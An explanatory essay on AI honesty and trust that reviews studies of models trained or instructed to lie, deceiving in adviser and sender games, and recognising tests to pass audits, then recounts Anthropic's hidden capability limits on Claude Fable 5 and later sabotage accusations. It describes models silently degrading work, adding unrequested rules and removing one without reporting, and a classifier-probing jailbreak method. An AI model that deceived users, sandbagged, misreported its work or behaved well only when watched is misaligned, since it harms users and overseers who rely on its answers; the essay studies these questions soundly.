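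The training clearly produced selective lying, but some of the lying spread beyond the intended subject. Even a user who was certain that the developer meant to keep its promise should have been only about 90% to 92% confident in answers outside that subject, not 95%. Users may therefore doubt both whether the developer intends to follow a published limit and whether the model does follow it. An honest developer can remove only the first doubt by proving its good faith.

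Even a low rate of false answers outside the chosen subject matters when most questions fall outside it. If one question in 100 concerned that subject, then out of every 10,000 questions GPT-4o would give about 65 false answers on that subject and about 295 on others. About 82% of its false answers would then be on subjects where the developer had promised the truth.

These figures probably overstate the leakage. The researchers compared their model with the original, not with one that had received the same training with accurate answers throughout, and any further training can make a model forget things. They also didn't optimise their training settings, and a developer would try harder to prevent leakage. However, music and geography are much easier to tell apart than toxic compounds and household chemicals, so a model trained to lie about toxic compounds could easily lie about household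 chemicals too.

GPT-4o erred more often in the other direction, telling the truth in 35% of cases on the subject chosen for deception. A poisoner could therefore learn something by asking in several ways. The published version, *Compromising Honesty and Harmlessness in Language Models via Covert Deception Attacks* (2026), reports that selective deception also works on high-stakes and ideologically charged subjects.

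### Does lying spread to other behaviour?

Vaugrante and colleagues also trained GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 100 misleading answers to random trivia questions, then gave them 150 prompts designed to draw out offensive remarks. A classifier rated each reply from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader was to find it toxic. The average score of the worst replies rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini. Training on false trivia had made both models ruder about religion, race and sex, although nobody had trained them to be rude.

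This training taught the models to be wrong about trivia in general and lacked the accurate answers that had marked the boundary in the first experiment, so it may exaggerate the effects of a carefully limited policy. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports contrary evidence. Mid-sized models trained on plausible but false reasoning they had generated usually behaved almost the same afterwards as models trained on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted a model's knowledge carried over only weakly to unrelated dishonesty.

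How far trained lying spreads is unclear and probably depends on what the training examples have in common. A developer could not assume that its model was safe just because another model had been.

Further training can also remove trained lying. Basani, Tan and Li (2026), in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, warn that when auditors retrain a deliberately deceptive model to make it reveal its deception, the retraining may erase the deception instead, so that the audit appears to have succeeded. For a developer with a deception policy, a routine update could likewise weaken the lies or change where they occur, and a test of last month's model might provide little evidence about the current one.

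Asking the model where it lies may not help either. Earlier researchers found that some models can describe a habit they learned from examples. Vaugrante and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with their own models, perhaps because they used small training sets.

### Keeping a lie going

A developer can also instruct a model to lie, without retraining it. In the same study, researchers tried this with questions about trivia, translation and arithmetic. After each false answer, they changed the subject, then asked the original question again in different words. The table shows the results when the instruction to lie was in the *system prompt*, the text a developer uses to set up the model before the user arrives. It covers only questions the model could normally answer.

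| Model | False first answer | False first and second answers | Two false answers that agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 71% | 64% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 39% | 34% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80% | 6% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 8% | 4% |

Gemini and Llama lied readily but mostly told the truth when asked the same question again. A chemist who asked either model twice would usually have got the right figure the second time, as would someone planning a poisoning. OpenAI's o1 stuck to its false answers on almost half of the questions, so asking it again would have helped much less.

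Where the instruction came from also mattered. When it was in the user's message instead of the system prompt, o1 refused every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet either refused to deceive or announced that it was doing so. All of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at keeping their false answers consistent.

### Models as biased advisers

*Truthful AI Advisors* tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in Crawford and Sobel's game, where the adviser wants the listener to choose a number somewhat higher than is best for her. It gave each model a true value and a stated bias, and collected nearly 40,000 messages. The table converts the biases to the ten-day scale used for the chemist's compound. Information is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (enough to place the true value within half a day). The observed figures exclude Llama 3.3 because it too often replied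 in the wrong format.

| Adviser's bias | Information predicted by theory, at most | Information observed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 days | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 days | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.8 days | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 1.2 days | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models gave the true value plus their bias, much as the adviser does in Kartik's model, rather than giving broad ranges. The exaggeration brought no advantage because the researchers' listener was a statistical program that subtracted the bias. The program had learned to do this from examples with known true values, which a chemist would not have.

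It made almost no difference whether the instructions told the models to maximise their own payoff or stressed honesty. The models may simply have named their preferred choice without considering honesty or deception, which would make this result less reassuring. Doing so would produce the same numbers, because the true value plus the bias is exactly the choice the adviser wants the listener to make.

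Some models could be vaguer when instructed differently. When the researchers told them how many ranges the theory allows, reasoning models named a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model. Models without extended reasoning almost never did. A developer could therefore get a reasoning model to be strategically vague by asking it to, and a model's plain answers under one set of instructions are weak evidence of how it would answer under another.

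In 80% of one batch of messages, GPT-5.5 gave the theory's exact seven ranges, but the original analysis software misclassified them as a crude division into two ranges. The researchers noticed the error only when they read the messages themselves. Measurements of an AI's honesty can be wrong if researchers misinterpret its answers.

### Models as listeners

AIs working for insurers or employers increasingly read other AIs' answers, and a chemist might likewise have one model check another's claims. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) tested five models in this role. A sender described a job applicant, an insurance claim or a used car, and could leave things out. The receiver could check some of the claims, but each check used part of a budget that covered only a few. If a perfectly reliable check contradicted a claim, the sender was penalized.

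Models that did well as senders often did poorly as receivers. As claims became easier or harder to check, senders switched between inventing facts, exaggerating and leaving things out. In one example, the sender of an insurance claim reported a laboratory test but omitted the patient's risk factors. The receiver noticed the omission, but wrongly took it as a sign of severe complaints and judged the claim too favourably.

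The researchers also recorded how often receivers rejected true claims, which they call paranoia. A checker that overreacts to being told about a deception policy would likewise reject true answers given to honest users. Receivers improved when Mahmud and colleagues gave them a written summary of strategies that had worked in earlier games. Someone using one model to check another's answers could provide a similar summary. However, the receivers had an important advantage over a user facing a hidden trigger, because they knew from the rules what the sender wanted and how reliable each check was.

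### The missing false-positive rate

None of these experiments measures *f*, the share of honest users' requests that would set off a trigger based on suspicion. The study of faked answers used ClearHarm (Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues, *ClearHarm*, 2025), a set of unambiguously harmful questions, such as how to construct chemical or biological threats. This set can show whether a model lies to malicious users, but it contains no questions from honest specialists such as chemists. A model that faked every answer in it might never lie to those specialists, or might lie to half of them.

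A direct test would ask a model the same ordinary questions twice, once as a plausible professional and once as someone who hints at bad intentions, and check both sets of answers against the truth. If 300 answers to professionals contained no lies, the tester could be about 95% confident that *f* was below 1% for questions of that kind. The test would have to include the kinds of questions the specialist asks, because a low average across all users could hide a 10% rate for her.

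Honest users may also get deceptive answers that no trigger explains. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for deception in 16 leading models on harmless prompts that didn't ask for it. They found that signs of deception increased with task difficulty for most models, and that larger models did not always do better. The chemist asks harder questions than most people, so if this pattern holds for her work, the answers she gets are less credible than average even before the developer adds a policy of lying.

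In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 agents gather resources in a simulated world, using prompts that did not mention deception. They classed about 29% of messages as deceptive when all the agents' goals were aligned, compared with 22% when the agents were competing. A rule that lets an AI deceive only its opponents would be hard to enforce on agents that behave like this. However, the study examined messages between agents in a simulation, so its findings may not apply to answers given to users.

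### From test prompts to real use

Researchers who look for failures tend to choose conditions that produce them. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran simulations to "actively look for substantial agentic misalignment" in frontier models from six companies. Such a search can show that a failure is possible, but not how often users encounter it. Short tests can also miss deception that appears over long interactions. In *LH-DECEPTION*, Xu and colleagues (2026) observed chains of deception in such interactions that a single question and answer would not reveal.

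A deployed AI combines a model with its developer's instructions and often a classifier that can block a question or pass it to a weaker model. Tests of the model alone don't detect the classifier's mistakes.

The harder problem is that models can often tell when they are being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that frontier models already do so with high reliability. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, training OpenAI's o3 against covert rule-breaking cut the rate of such behavior from 13% to 0.4%. Awareness of being tested probably accounted for part of the improvement, and some deception remained in a test that resembled real chats.

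The same doubt applies to comparisons between old and new models. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* found risky behaviour at rates from 14% to 73% across 11 reasoning models. Newer generations did much better, which may mean that they behave better or that they have learned to recognise the test. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that testers must allow for the second possibility if their results are to be informative about real use.

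An audit could be much weaker if the AI can recognise the auditor's questions. Suppose an AI lies in 5% of its answers outside the published limit, but recognises 80% of an auditor's questions and answers those truthfully. Only 1% of the answers the auditor sees are then lies. Even an auditor who detects every lie has a 37% chance of finding none in 100 answers, compared with 0.6% if the AI recognised none of the questions. A user who was 90% sure before the audit that the limit held should be only 96% sure after a clean result, instead of 99.9%.

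## The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5 and what users believed afterwards

For about two days in June 2026, Anthropic's policy was to silently give some customers weaker help than its newest model could provide. Anthropic had disclosed the policy but not who would be affected or when. Users found the disclosure within hours, and some still cited it in November when they accused newer Claude models of sabotaging their work.

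### Two days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June with a 319-page system card, a document that reports a model's test results and safeguards. Most of the new safeguards were visible to users. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or *distillation* (training another model on Claude's answers), the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice.

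Fable 5 would still answer requests "targeting frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, but less effectively. Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. "These safeguards will not be visible to the user," Anthropic wrote. It has since replaced that wording, but Willison (2026) preserved it in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*. Anthropic estimated that the safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

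The system card named three possible methods. *Prompt modification* changes the text the model receives, for example by adding an instruction the user can't see. A *steering vector* is a set of numbers that engineers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour in a particular way. Panfilov and colleagues used a similar technique to raise and lower a model's rate of deliberate errors. *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* trains only a small part of a model or a small add-on to it. The passage didn't indicate how much worse the answers would be.

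Anyone who read only the launch announcement would have missed these limits. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay posted on LessWrong the day after the release, the announcement listed the areas the classifiers covered, left out frontier LLM development, and promised to tell users whenever a weaker model took over.

The backlash began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes critics who agree on little else. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the hidden limits "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called them "secret sabotage". By early afternoon on 10 June, Goldman reported that Anthropic would make the safeguard visible and quoted a spokesperson as saying, "We made the wrong tradeoff."

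Under the new arrangement, Opus 4.8 would answer flagged requests and the user would see a notice every time. Software that used the model directly would receive a refusal with a reason. On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of its *System Card* (2026). The changelog records that an earlier version described different safeguards, but the safeguards section now describes only the visible ones.

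### Weaker help without a false statement

Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 how to spread a training run over 500 chips. Fable 5 would be lying if it told her a setting was safe when its own reasoning showed that the setting would ruin the run. Under silent degradation, it might instead give her a plan that works but leaves the chips idle a fifth of the time. Every sentence in that plan could be true, and she would be deceived only about whether it was the best Fable 5 could do. If the run cost $1 million, the idle time would waste $200,000.

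The loss therefore goes beyond credibility. The engineer's plan is correct in that it runs, but she could discover that something was missing only by comparing it with a better plan, and she asked because she didn't have one.

In practice, the difference between hidden limits and lying is less clear. A model deliberately made less capable will also make more mistakes, including false statements. The LessWrong essay described a hypothetical case in which a hidden safeguard might lead the model to insert a subtle bug in the code. Anthropic's wording didn't suggest this, but "limit effectiveness" didn't clearly exclude it either.

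The policy was also hard to reconcile with the constitution Anthropic had published in January, which says Claude should not give a watered-down answer while pretending otherwise. Anthropic could argue that the constitution governs what the model chooses to do, whereas the policy changed the model from outside, but the engineer gets the same plan either way. Going by the constitution alone, she would have thought there was almost no chance of receiving a deliberately weakened answer. Users would need rules that cover the developer's own interventions as well as the model's behaviour.

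### Why Anthropic hid the limits

Anthropic limited this kind of help because it thought Fable 5 might speed up other developers who were building equally dangerous systems without equally good safeguards. In the revised system card, Anthropic concedes that it is still uncertain how severe this risk is. Its terms of service already forbade customers to use Claude to develop competing models, but Anthropic wanted to avoid helping "the actors most willing to violate these terms".

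Anthropic gave its reason for the secrecy later, when it apologized. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces a statement in which Anthropic said that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. Anthropic said that invisible safeguards can target requests more narrowly, and that it had chosen them to release the model quickly with very few false positives.

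Visible safeguards are vulnerable to probing. The LessWrong essay cites boundary-point jailbreaking, a method from the UK AI Security Institute that repeatedly rewrites a prompt according to whether a classifier flags it. The attacker can use each visible refusal to guide the next rewrite, but a slightly worse answer provides no clear signal. This is presumably also why a hidden safeguard can be narrower. Attackers will search along the edge of a visible one, so the developer has to leave a margin, and harmless requests fall within it.

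Another question in the essay is why Anthropic, if secrecy is more robust, did not use it for cybersecurity, where the danger seems more serious. Judging by its statement, Anthropic may have hidden the AI research safeguard because it had run out of time to build a good visible one. A lack of time justifies a hidden safeguard only until a visible one is ready.

Anthropic published no false-positive rates for either version of the safeguard, but we can estimate how many more false positives an honest user should accept if the safeguard is visible. Suppose that an AI is right 95% of the time when nothing interferes, and that a hidden safeguard makes 1% of her answers wrong. If a wrong answer harms her nine times as much as a right one helps, she is better off with open refusals as long as they affect fewer than 19% of her requests. If the harm and the benefit are equal, open refusals are better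 only up to about 2%. A bad answer can do a lot of harm to people who train large models, so most of them should probably prefer a visible safeguard with more false positives to a hidden one with fewer. They have even more reason to do so because Opus 4.8 still answers the refused requests.

False positives did follow the change. One LessWrong commenter reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while checking doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. The work was good enough that the commenter would have missed the switch without the notice.

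It is unclear whether hidden limits would have held back the people Anthropic was worried about, because the policy ended before anyone could find out. Another commenter predicted that a Chinese laboratory would need only a few hours to learn the pattern and would then treat a weakened answer as a refusal. Someone replied that a laboratory that had never seen the model's full-strength research might struggle to tell it from the weakened version.

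### What a failed request would have meant

The safeguard would have weakened the answers to about three in every 10,000 requests, so it would rarely have affected an average user. But Anthropic expected most of those requests to come from a few organisations, and the effect on them would have depended on their share of all requests. If they sent 0.1% of the total, the safeguard would have weakened about 30% of the answers they received (0.03 divided by 0.1), compared with about 3% if they sent 1%.

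Suppose that 20% of requests fail for ordinary reasons and that every weakened request also fails. If *q* is the share of a user's requests that the safeguard weakens, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a given failure was deliberate:

P(deliberate | failure) = q / (q + 0.2(1 − q))

| User | Requests weakened | Requests that succeed | Chance that a failure was deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average user | 0.03% | 79.98% | 0.15% |
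| Affected organisation with heavy use | 3% | 77.6% | 13% |
| Affected organisation with average use | 30% | 56% | 68% |

An average user whose request failed should have blamed an ordinary error. If an engineer worked at an organisation where the safeguard weakened 30% of requests, she should have blamed Anthropic for a failure, and she would have been right about 68% of the time. If only half of weakened requests failed, she would have been right about 52% of the time.

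Nobody knew which row they were in. Suppose a researcher on AI safety thinks there is one chance in ten that her group is among the affected organisations, and that the safeguard would weaken 30% of its requests if so. On average, she should expect the safeguard to weaken 3% of her requests, and after one failure she should think there is a 13% chance that it was deliberate. Her suspicion would be about 90 times that of the average user, even if the safeguard never affects her group.

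She could try to detect the safeguard by counting failures. If she knew that the ordinary failure rate was 20%, she would need about 25 requests to notice that the safeguard was weakening 30% of the answers, and about 2,200 to notice that it was weakening 3%. But Fable 5 was a day old, so she couldn't know that rate. She could disguise half of her requests as work on something harmless and compare the results, but a determined competitor would have more reason to go to that trouble.

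### The critics' case

The LessWrong essay describes safety researchers in much this position. Its author had spoken to many friends in the field, and almost none could tell whether their research would trigger the safeguard, so they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. This is informal evidence from one person's acquaintances, but it fits the partial pooling of specialists in the signaling models.

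Users were uncertain largely because the phrase "frontier LLM development" is vague. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that a pretraining pipeline consists of a data loader and a plan for dividing up the data, and that the code is the same whether someone is training a frontier system or a small model for their own product. Anthropic's terms of service were no clearer. The competition clause, as the essay quotes it, covers developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

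mkotlikov's main objection is that users can recover from a visible mistake but not from a hidden one, because someone with a silently weakened answer blames the difficulty of the problem, her data or her own prompt. The LessWrong essay adds that Anthropic would lose the complaints that had helped it to improve earlier safeguards, and that outsiders might not notice if the safeguard gradually widened.

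Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies how AI systems are evaluated, objected that evaluators could no longer tell whether Fable 5 was unable to do a task or had been restricted from doing it well. If it succeeded on 56% of a set of model-development tasks, that might be its true success rate, or the model might succeed 80% of the time without a safeguard that spoiled 30% of its attempts. Buyers would want to know which, as would anyone estimating how close AI is to improving itself.

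Visible safeguards also cause evaluators problems, but manageable ones. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Anthropic's coding tool recorded a switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model had done each task. Those who used the model through its API got a refusal, which they could either count as a failure or handle by sending the task to Opus 4.8. Their scores for Fable 5 depended on that choice, but they could at least report it.

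Other critics cared less about secrecy than about who benefited from it. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the leading model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He said this would advance the frontier and concentrate power. According to Goldman's report, Ball thought the policy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate safety concerns to justify monopoly.

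### The accusations of November

In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and announced that it had limited both models. According to the announcement, quoted in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026), Anthropic had held back research skills during training that could most directly speed up AI development. The new models were therefore only about as good as Claude Opus 5.5 at optimising code for AI chips and improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic added that it did not alter these skills while the models were serving users, and that a small set of topics would trigger a visible switch to Opus 5.

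A limit like this makes the model worse at certain tasks for everyone, and the developer has announced it, so it isn't conditional deception. Users can still be unsure exactly which tasks it affects.

On 24 November, the AI developer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models used for research would "try to sabotage the work at every stage". Schirano, whose LinkedIn profile mentions contract work as an engineer at Anthropic, had built a tool called DoNotSabotage that sent such work to models from OpenAI or Google instead. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) reports that the post had nearly 3 million views.

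Two days later, a developer who posts as Astropulse compared two image models. The one built with Claude had gone through 24,000 training steps, while the one built with Google's Gemini Neon had needed only 4,000. Astropulse then had Gemini Neon examine other projects and reported that Claude had "spiked every codebase it touched". Removing Claude's changes reportedly made one project produce its output 1.6 times faster.

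Jake Kozloski, who runs the dating company Keeper, wrote that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had "intentionally sabotaged" a model for estimating IQ, according to Pearl (2026) in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic answered that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work". Arbus called the hidden limits of June a mistake and complained that people were circulating screenshots of the outdated system card. Arbus thought many of the reports looked like what Anthropic calls *overcaution*, in which Claude sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task. Kozloski's account could fit this description. The model apparently agreed to add a rule about race, later removed it, and didn't report the removal. For the user, this is still a form of silent degradation, even though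 no developer planned it.

Anthropic's visible safeguard also still made mistakes. KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), from a German site for IT professionals, cites Anthropic's warning in its documentation that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the refusal category for frontier models. The article adds that Fable 5.2's training limits could affect work that users regard as ordinary machine learning.

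Breunig attributes the uproar to the fact that "the trust is gone" among people working at the leading edge of AI, largely because of the decision in June. The models of reputation after a breach predict something similar. For example, two engineers might both read Arbus's denial, but one thinks there is a 10% chance that Anthropic has secretly kept the June safeguard, while the other thinks there is a 1% chance. If the safeguard still existed, it would spoil 30% of their requests, and 20% of other requests fail anyway. After five failures in a row, the first engineer should be 85% sure that the safeguard is still there, and the second 34% sure.

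Those figures assume a project of ordinary difficulty. If the project is so unfamiliar that an honest model would fail 60% of the time, the same five failures should raise the engineers' suspicions only from 10% to 22% and from 1% to 2.5%. Breunig thinks unfamiliar work explains much of the reported sabotage. Models do worse on work unlike anything in their training. They also make many decisions without asking, because users complain when a model keeps checking in. A decision the user dislikes then looks like incompetence or sabotage.

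Breunig had run into this himself. In a series of experiments, a stray remark or question led Claude to silently change several variables before the next run, which then had to be repeated. Written instructions to change one thing at a time largely solved the problem. Models from other companies made similar mistakes, as did models with their safety training removed, which counts against the idea that Anthropic's safeguards were responsible.

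### Confessions and rival auditors

Some of the accusers had asked Claude to explain itself. Schirano reported that it "will admit 'it was a mistake'", and screenshots of such admissions seem to have persuaded many people. Breunig argues that they prove nothing, because a model will almost always apologise after a long and disappointing session, even for a good decision. Breunig suggests testing this by pretending to be angry about excellent work.

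A confession is evidence of guilt only if a guilty model is more likely to confess than an innocent one. Suppose that, when challenged, a model that sabotaged a project confesses 95% of the time and one that didn't confesses 90% of the time. A user who thought there was a 13% chance of sabotage before the confession should raise her estimate to only about 14% afterwards. She would learn slightly more from a denial, but users have little reason to post screenshots of denials. Cheng and Hsiaw's listeners faced a similar problem because honest and dishonest sources could produce the same messages.

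Anthropic's researchers have found that the company's models express caution about self-reports. Breunig quotes the system card for the 5.2 models, in which every response endorsing the constitution also included a warning that the endorsement should not be trusted, because the model had been trained on the document.

Astropulse's audit by Gemini Neon is better evidence than a confession because it identified specific changes whose effect a person could measure by removing them. The code ran 1.6 times faster without Claude's changes, so something was wrong with them. But an ordinary mistake can also slow code down, and Arbus had already granted that other agents might find Claude's mistakes. To show sabotage, someone would have to give the auditor unlabeled code from several models and find more damage in Claude's code on machine-learning projects than on other projects of similar difficulty.

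### Xinya Du's test

The researcher Xinya Du tried something more systematic within days of the accusations. Du (2026), in *Does Task Framing Change How Claude Code Works?*, kept the model and the tasks the same and changed only what the model was told about the purpose of its work. The model was Claude Opus 5.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In the original version of the study, it worked through 295 sessions under three descriptions:

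- the task alone, with nothing added;
- the task with a note that the code would become training data for a new model;
- the same note with a further statement that no human would review the output.

If Claude sabotages work that might help a competitor, its code should get worse when it is told about the new model, and perhaps even worse when it is told that nobody will check.

One task was KernelBench, in which the model rewrites part of an AI program so that it runs faster on a graphics chip. A session passed only if the new code compiled, gave correct results on fresh inputs and ran faster than the original. The other task was to find and fix a bug that Du had planted in the training script of nanoGPT, a small language model. KIberblick's *Claude-Sabotage* (2026) gives further figures for both tasks. The table compares the plain task with the full description, which mentioned the new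 model and the lack of review.

| Measure | Plain task | Full description |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench sessions that passed, first run | 92% | 69% |
| KernelBench sessions that hit the 20-minute limit, first run | 5% | 39% |
| nanoGPT sessions that fixed the bug | 100% | 100% |
| Average number of model turns per nanoGPT session | 4.8 | 5.7 |

The drop from 92% to 69%, which looks like sabotage, came from a run that covered only eight program architectures. When Du repeated it with 36 others, the relative drop shrank from 25% to 7%, with a confidence interval from 25% worse to 11% better, so the true difference could easily be zero. In the rerun, the shorter note, about training data alone, also led to worse results than the full description did, which is not what we should expect from a model that sabotages unreviewed work.

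The time limit probably explains part of the original drop. Under the full description, Claude took longer, and far more of its sessions ran out of time. KIberblick reports that seven of the interrupted sessions had saved some code, and that the code from five of them passed when Du tested it. Claude also took about 19% more turns on the nanoGPT bug, in about the same time and with the same result. Du notes that a model holding back would be expected to do less work. Claude may have been checking its work more carefully, but the study doesn't establish why it took the extra turns.

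Du has since enlarged the study. *Don't ask your coding agent if it worked* (Zafar, 2026) describes the version available on 4 December, which covers 855 sessions and adds a description in which a staff engineer reviews every line and signs off by name. With a limit of 60 minutes instead of 20, about nine in ten KernelBench sessions passed under every description. The sessions without review still ran 25% longer than the plain ones and took 22% more turns. Those with a named reviewer were slightly shorter than the plain ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Claude fixed the nanoGPT bug in all 162 sessions.

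This is fairly good evidence that Opus 5.5 does not do worse work on these tasks when told the work will help build a new model. It is much weaker evidence about the accusations as a whole. Du didn't test Fable 5.2, the model whose research skills Anthropic had limited. Du also didn't test other companies' models or try tasks unrelated to AI, so the extra effort may be a general response to hearing that nobody will check. In the first KernelBench run, the model could also have read comments in the testing script that revealed the study's purpose.

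The design also could not detect a safeguard like the one from June, which would respond to the content of a request, such as code for AI chips, because that content was the same under every description. If such a safeguard had silently weakened all of Claude's work on this kind of code, it would have lowered every group's results equally, and the comparison would have shown no difference. Finding it would require comparing equally hard tasks inside and outside the suspected topic, or comparing the public model with an unrestricted copy. Only Anthropic and its partners could make the second comparison.

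Zafar, who builds tools for coding agents, takes a practical lesson from Du's decision in the study to grade the code and ignore everything the model reported about it. Zafar also recommends treating "the check did not finish" as a separate result from "it worked" and "it failed".

### Other reasons for the distrust

Nobody seems to have measured how much users believed Claude before June, after the reversal or in November. The evidence of distrust consists of posts, view counts and reports from people who chose to speak up. The three million views don't show how many people believed the accusation. Many people also clicked on Du's study, and its discussion on the forum Hacker News drew nearly as many votes as the accusation did.

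Even if trust fell, the hidden limits may not have been the main cause. Commercial rivalry would have made some people suspicious whatever Anthropic disclosed. Anthropic sells models and had restricted help to people who might build competing ones, just over a week after confidentially filing to go public. The LessWrong essay treats the restriction and the secrecy as separate grievances, either of which would probably have caused an uproar on its own. Willison welcomed the move to visible safeguards but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Epic Games executive Tim Sweeney distinguished hidden limits from open ones in November, writing that silently weakening work that competes with one's own business is sabotage, and that open refusals are different, though still not good.

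Some users in November may also have noticed limits that Anthropic had announced. Breunig mentions a benchmark of AI development on which Fable 5.2 does worse than GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. A customer who buys the newest Claude and finds it worse than a rival at research on language models has noticed a real difference, and she could reasonably guess that it was sabotage if she hasn't read the announcement.

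Ordinary errors may also explain some of the distrust that Breunig traces to June, and some of it may be older. Goldman notes that earlier in 2026, developers had accused Anthropic of quietly changing Claude Code in ways that made it worse.

The best evidence that secrecy itself did damage comes from comparing two of Fable 5's limits. At launch, the model openly blocked almost all biology queries, as Constantin reported, and this became a running joke. The hidden safeguard would have affected three requests in 10,000, yet Ethan Caballero, in a post quoted by Pearl, said it made AI researchers angrier than he had ever seen them. The number of affected requests can't explain the difference in reaction. The comparison is rough, because AI researchers are unusually vocal on social media and Anthropic competes with some of them but not with biologists.

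The November accusations also went well beyond the subject of the June policy. The hidden limits applied to frontier language models, but Astropulse was training a small image model and Kozloski was building a dating service. Distrust may have spread from one topic to others, perhaps because users couldn't see where the limits lay. In Kozloski's case, though, a more direct explanation is that Claude objected to sorting people by race. The clearest link to June is the screenshots of the old system card that Arbus complained about. Anthropic had withdrawn the policy after two days, but people were still sharing the page that described it more than five months later.
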